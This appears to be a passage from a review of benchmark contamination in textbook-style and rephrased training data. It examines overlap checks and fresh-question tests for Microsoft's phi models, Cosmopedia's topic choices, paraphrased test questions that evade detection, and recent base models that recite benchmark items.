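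The choice of questions also makes the gains look larger, because every test question in these studies is about the documents that the researchers rewrote. In the earlier formula, s is close to 1, so any improvement in m shows up in full. A general benchmark covers only a tiny part of the web, so most rewritten pages contain nothing that it tests. Rewriting could make many facts from those pages retrievable without changing the benchmark score.

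Facts in a small collection also compete with little other text, and such competition lowered recall in the Active Reading experiments. A student model pretrained on trillions of tokens must retain each fact through all later training, while the students here were tested soon after training on the source.

Researchers could measure the effect of rephrasing at full scale by planting invented facts in an ordinary pretraining set. Each fact would appear equally often, some in one wording and others in several, and a few would also appear as questions. None of the studies here did this. The closest is the celebrity experiment, in which varied text about some people made facts about others retrievable. If ordinary web text has the same effect, rewriting will help most with facts that appear on very few pages and in a form unlike the rest of the training data.

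## New test questions, overlap checks and the choice of topics

A model may well have seen the questions in a public benchmark during its earlier training, since anyone can download them, but it cannot have seen questions about invented people. In 2023, the possibility that models had seen the test questions dominated arguments about Microsoft's phi models, the best-known models trained on textbook-style data. Critics made three complaints that are easy to confuse: the training data might contain the test questions, the developers might have chosen topics because the tests cover them, or the model might have had practice with the format.

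Any of these would inflate a score, but they predict different results when the test changes:

| Change to the test | Memorised questions | Topics chosen to match | Practice with the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, same subjects and format | Score falls | Score holds | Score holds |
| Same questions, new format | Score may fall | Score holds | Score falls |
| New subjects, same format | Score falls | Score falls | Score holds |

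Most checks on the phi models used new questions in the old format, so they could detect only memorised questions.

### Phi-1's coding exercises

HumanEval has 164 programming problems. Each gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. To train phi-1, Gunasekar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write about 880,000 short exercises with the same layout. After pretraining on selected code and generated textbooks, phi-1 solved 29% of HumanEval. Further training on the exercises raised this to 50.6%.

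The researchers first looked for runs of 13 words that appeared in both the exercises and the test. Four HumanEval problems shared such a run with an exercise, and all four were false alarms. One pair, for example, shared only a definition of "frequency".

But some exercises closely matched test problems in different wording. One HumanEval problem is to find the two closest numbers in a list, and one exercise is to find the two closest holes on a line, with a solution that is almost the same line by line. Gunasekar and colleagues therefore also compared the structure of the code, removed the exercises that resembled HumanEval problems, and retrained the model. The table shows how many problems each model solved after the strictest removal, which took out 354,000 exercises. StarCoder is an open model about 12 times as large as phi-1.

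| HumanEval problems | Phi-1 | Phi-1 after removal | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a close match among the exercises (116) | 69 | 61 | 53 |
| Without a close match (48) | 14 | 13 | 15 |
| All (164) | 83 | 74 | 68 |

Gunasekar and colleagues write that the retrained model still beat StarCoder by a large margin, and conclude that contamination does not explain phi-1's performance. But the margin had fallen from 15 problems to six, and a lead that small on a 164-problem test could easily be chance. All of phi-1's original lead came from problems with a close match among the exercises.

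But the close matches may matter less than this suggests. Problems with a close match were easier for StarCoder too, probably because they are standard programming tasks. Removing 40% of the exercises also gave the model less practice of every kind.

About three-quarters of the gain from the exercises remained after the removal, since the retrained model scored 45.1% and the model without exercises 29%. Near-copies cannot explain this remaining gain. It could come from real programming skill or from practice with the format, since the remaining 525,000 exercises all had HumanEval's layout. The removal also did not cover the generated textbooks, where GPT-3.5 could have reproduced parts of HumanEval, which had been public since 2021.

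A separate team, which had no access to the exercises or the final model, also wrote 50 unusual problems in the HumanEval format. GPT-4 graded the answers, with partial credit. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, compared with 51% and 34% on HumanEval. Gunasekar and colleagues call phi-1's score on the new problems significantly higher than StarCoder's, but a gap of one point does not support that. Phi-1 did match a much larger model on problems it could not have memorised, and training on the exercises had raised its score on them from 37% to 52%.

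The exercises may also have made phi-1's existing knowledge easier to use. After training on them, phi-1 wrote better programs with Pygame and Tkinter, two graphics libraries that the exercises did not cover. Gunasekar and colleagues suggest that the exercises helped the model reorganise what it had learned in pretraining, but their evidence is a handful of chosen examples. Other examples in the paper show how much phi-1 depended on the wording of a request. It could write a three-layer neural network but not a four-layer one, unless the prompt began with a line that loaded the right library.

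### Phi-1.5's 20,000 topics

For phi-1.5, Li and colleagues chose 20,000 topics and generated text about them. The model's training data contained no web pages, and its only human-written text was code. To see what the generated text contributed, the team also trained two models of the same size, one on filtered web pages and code alone, and the other on a mixture of web pages, code and generated text.

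| Test | Web text only | Phi-1.5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, what a pronoun refers to | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions on a passage | 63.2 | 75.8 | 72.8 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 32.9 | 44.4 | 44.9 |
| SIQA, social situations | 41.4 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 27.4 | 37.2 | 36.0 |
| MMLU, academic subjects | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| PIQA, everyday physical tasks | 74.3 | 76.6 | 77.0 |
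| HellaSwag, continuing a scene | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 |

Adding web pages to the generated text made little difference, even though the model trained on both used twice as many training tokens as phi-1.5. The generated text raised scores by 10 points or more on several tests but did not raise the score on HellaSwag.

According to Li and colleagues, the topics included science, daily activities and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people think). These subjects are close to those of ARC, PIQA and SIQA. The similarity doesn't necessarily mean that anyone chose the topics with the tests in mind, because the aim was to teach common sense, which those tests are supposed to measure.

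The 13-point gain on WinoGrande is hard to attribute to practice with questions and answers. Each item is a sentence with a gap to fill, and training on question-answer rewrites of web pages did not raise WinoGrande scores in the 2024 experiments on C4. The choice of topics, reasoning skill or contamination is a more likely cause.

### The dispute over phi-1.5

Soon after the release, the researcher Susan Zhang posted examples on Twitter in which phi-1.5 solved mathematics problems laid out as in a benchmark but failed when the layout changed slightly. Zhang took this as a sign of memorisation, and called on Microsoft to publish the training data. Rylan Schaeffer turned the suspicion into satire with a paper called *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need*. (The joke lasted: *"All You Need" is Not All You Need for a Paper Title* (2025), a light-hearted study of such titles, names it as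 an inspiration.)

Zhang's examples do not show whether the model had memorised the problems. A model that had memorised them might fail when the layout changed, but so might one that had learned to do arithmetic only in that layout. A better test would keep the layout and change the problem.

Maini, who later led the work on *Rephrasing the Web*, discussed the dispute in a blog post. Maini mentioned that the phi-1.5 team had responded to the accusation, but focused instead on the choice of topics, arguing that a developer who knows what the tests cover can generate text on those subjects without copying a question. Textbooks are all you need, Maini wrote, "if you know which exam you are preparing for". Maini did not accuse Microsoft of doing this deliberately, but pointed out that the phi-1.5 report does not explain how the team selected the topics.

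Microsoft's description of phi-1.5 recommends prompts formatted as questions and answers, chats or code. Maini inferred from this that the pretraining text contained a lot of such material, and objected to comparing phi-1.5 with models that had not been trained on it. Maini also found it misleading that Li and colleagues had stressed phi-1.5's lack of separate instruction training.

To test the point about topics, Maini had GPT-4 generate 120 items about internet slang, such as the meaning of "GTG". A program scored each model's completion by its word overlap with the right answer. Falcon-RW-1B, a web-trained model of similar size, scored 0.228 and phi-1.5 scored 0.158. The gap is consistent with slang being missing from phi-1.5's training topics. But the reference answers were only a few words long, and phi-1.5 often keeps generating text after answering, which could also have lowered its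 score.

Phi-1.5 was also worse at predicting ordinary text than OPT-1.3B, an older model of the same size that it easily beat on the benchmarks. Its perplexity on the Pile was on average 2.1 times as high, and it did better only on StackExchange and GitHub, which resemble its training data. Maini grants that the comparison is unfair to a model trained on generated text, but considers it no more unfair than testing OPT on benchmark questions it wasn't trained for.

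### Topics in Cosmopedia

Hugging Face was more open about its topics when it made Cosmopedia in 2024. The team took some from educational sources, including Stanford courses and Khan Academy, and most from web pages it had sorted into groups. It dropped groups with little educational value, such as celebrity gossip. Early models trained on the textbooks lacked common sense, so the team added stories about everyday life.

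Those choices are consistent with Cosmopedia's later results. In the DatologyAI comparison, adding it to web text helped with school science but not with BoolQ, and a model that Niklaus and colleagues trained on it alone did very badly on TriviaQA. Because Cosmopedia leaves out celebrities, it will not help much with trivia. However, no experiment has varied its topics while keeping the textbook style, so the size of the effect of topic choice is unknown.

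Early models lacked common sense, and adding stories to the training data to fix this is ordinary good practice. It also shows how a dataset's topics can move closer to those of the tests without anyone intending to cheat.

### Fresh problems in the style of GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested whether models had memorised questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They created 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K, called the new set GSM1k and kept it private. People wrote all the problems without help from language models, after seeing three GSM8K examples each.

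This kind of comparison works only if the new test is as hard as the old one. The researchers matched the two tests on the number of steps and the size of the answers. They also showed people four GSM8K problems and a new one, and asked them to pick out the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models trained only on text from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets.

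The table gives scores for selected models. The scores in the last column come from a second prompt, which used solved examples from outside GSM8K and a different wording for the answer. Phi-3 came in versions that accept prompts of up to 4,000 or 128,000 tokens.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
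| Phi-3-mini, 4k | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3-mini, 128k | 75.7 | 74.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3-medium, 4k | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3-medium, 128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.1 | 11.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |

The largest drop was 8 points. (An earlier version of the paper gave 13, which is the figure Discover's *How Leaky Datasets Undermine AI Math Reasoning Claims* uses.) Zhang and colleagues describe the Phi and Mistral families as systematically overfitted, meaning they do better on the public test than on equivalent new problems. The strongest models of the time showed almost no gap.

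The six phi models had an average gap of 3.8 points with the standard prompt and 2.3 with the second. Each gap has a standard error of about 1.3 to 2 points, and several changed a lot with the prompt. Only phi-1.5 had a gap of around 5 points with both prompts. Llama 3 8B also had a gap of 5.4 points with the standard prompt, so such gaps are not limited to models known for textbook-style data.

A simple formula shows how much memorisation these gaps could represent. Suppose that a model has memorised a share r of the public problems and solves the others as often as new ones. GSM8K has no answer choices, so guessing hardly matters, and the score on new problems is the product kf from the earlier formula, with k now the share of problems the model can solve. Then:

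GSM8K score = r + (1 − r)kf

gap = r(1 − kf)

With the standard prompt, r is about 7% for phi-1.5 and 13% for phi-2. Even if memorisation caused the whole gap, it would not explain most of their scores. On new problems, phi-1.5 scored more than twice as high as Llama 2 7B, a model five times its size, and phi-2 came within about 4 points of Llama 2 70B. The web-only version of phi-1.5 had scored below 3% on GSM8K, although in a different set-up.

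The formula also shows that GSM1k cannot separate mathematical skill from practice with the format. Two models can have the same kf, and so the same gap, when one has more skill and the other has had more practice. The new problems look just like the old ones, and the standard prompt includes five solved examples from GSM8K, so practice with such problems raises both scores equally. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave older and newer models the same practice, the newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K disappeared, so the effect of practice can be far larger than any gap in the table.

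Memorised questions may not explain the whole gap either. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had a gap of 7 points but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had used generated data to train a program that rewarded correct reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that those rewards revealed how to solve GSM8K problems. Developers can also cause a gap by collecting data similar to a benchmark or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it.

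### Phi-4 and a new contest

For the same purpose, Microsoft tested phi-4 on the November 2024 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which are multiple-choice contests for school students. The questions appeared after Abdin and colleagues had collected phi-4's training data, so the model cannot have memorised them. Phi-4 did well, which is good evidence that it could solve new problems.

The AMC has used the same layout for many years, with 25 questions and five choices for each, and past papers are easy to find online. A model could therefore have trained on many examples of both the format and the usual types of problem. The contest also doesn't test factual knowledge, where phi-4 was weak.

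### Paraphrases that overlap checks miss

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Catch me if you can!* that paraphrasing test questions easily defeats the usual search for runs of words shared by the training data and the test. They reworded test questions or translated them into another language, then trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the new versions. The model scored 85.9% on MMLU, about as high as GPT-4, and also reached GPT-4's level on HumanEval and GSM8K. A standard overlap check found no contamination.

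Comparing numerical representations of the texts worked poorly too. A reworded American history question looked about as similar to the original as other American history questions did. Yang and colleagues got better results by using such a comparison only to find the training items most similar to a test question, then asking GPT-4 whether each was a rewording of it.

They had added the paraphrases on purpose, so the score shows how much damage contamination could do, not how much it usually does. But they also found a reworded test question in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 instructions and answers that a GPT model had generated without being asked to copy a benchmark. Phi-1's exercise about holes on a line could have arisen in the same way, or GPT-3.5 may have produced it because it is a common exercise.

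Overlap checks also raise false alarms, especially on multiple-choice tests. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), the paper behind the blog post, gives an example of two different MMLU questions with identical answer options. For phi-4, Abdin and colleagues searched for runs of 13 and 7 words shared with 20 benchmarks, but ignored a list of common phrases, including a string of "true" and "false" options that could belong to many questions.

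Overlap checks can miss reworded test questions, and this weakness matters most for rephrased data. Niklaus and colleagues found fewer overlaps in their rewrites than in the source, but the number would fall whether the generator had dropped the test questions or only reworded them.

Checking the source text before rewriting avoids part of this problem. Tao and colleagues checked both the documents they retrieved and the finished books, flagging any that shared a run of 13 words with a test. For the benchmarks in their main comparison, they flagged 12,825 source documents, which contained about 0.07% of the tokens. So few documents are unlikely to explain a broad gain, but checking the sources this way cannot detect paraphrases already on the web or test questions the generator has memorized.

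### Test questions in recent base models

Contamination has since become more blatant in some models. In November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues tested four public base models (models before instruction training) on 20 benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the right answers. The researchers counted a question only if the model reproduced it in full, with its options and answer.

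| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | under 0.1% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | under 0.1% |

ERNIE had the highest average score of the four models, 85.2%. When the researchers marked every reproduced question as wrong, its average fell to 68.6%, the lowest. The DeepSeek and Hy3 models lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points. This adjustment may lower scores too much, because a model might have solved some of those questions without having seen them.

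The researchers did not inspect any training data, so this evidence does not show that the leaked questions came from generated text. ERNIE wrote out HumanEval problems in their original order and kept a typing error, "examble", which a generator would probably have corrected. This suggests that the training data contained direct copies. A model trained on paraphrased questions could completely pass this test for leaks, because the researchers did not count paraphrases.

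Qin, Xie and colleagues treat generating examples similar to a benchmark's as a separate practice, which they call "benchmaxxing". As evidence, they repeated a comparison of programming agents from MaxxBench, for which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo had changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. Training on generated practice tasks could have caused these drops, but so could other kinds of training aimed at the benchmark, or the changed tasks could have been harder.

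Leaked test questions are a greater danger when the student starts from a public base model than when researchers train it from scratch on text they can search. If two students start from the same contaminated model, the leak raises both scores and can hide a real difference between their training texts. Questions may also leak through the generator, since a model that can recite HumanEval problems can also write them into a textbook. TriviaQA seems much less exposed, since none of the four models reproduced more than 0.3% of its questions.
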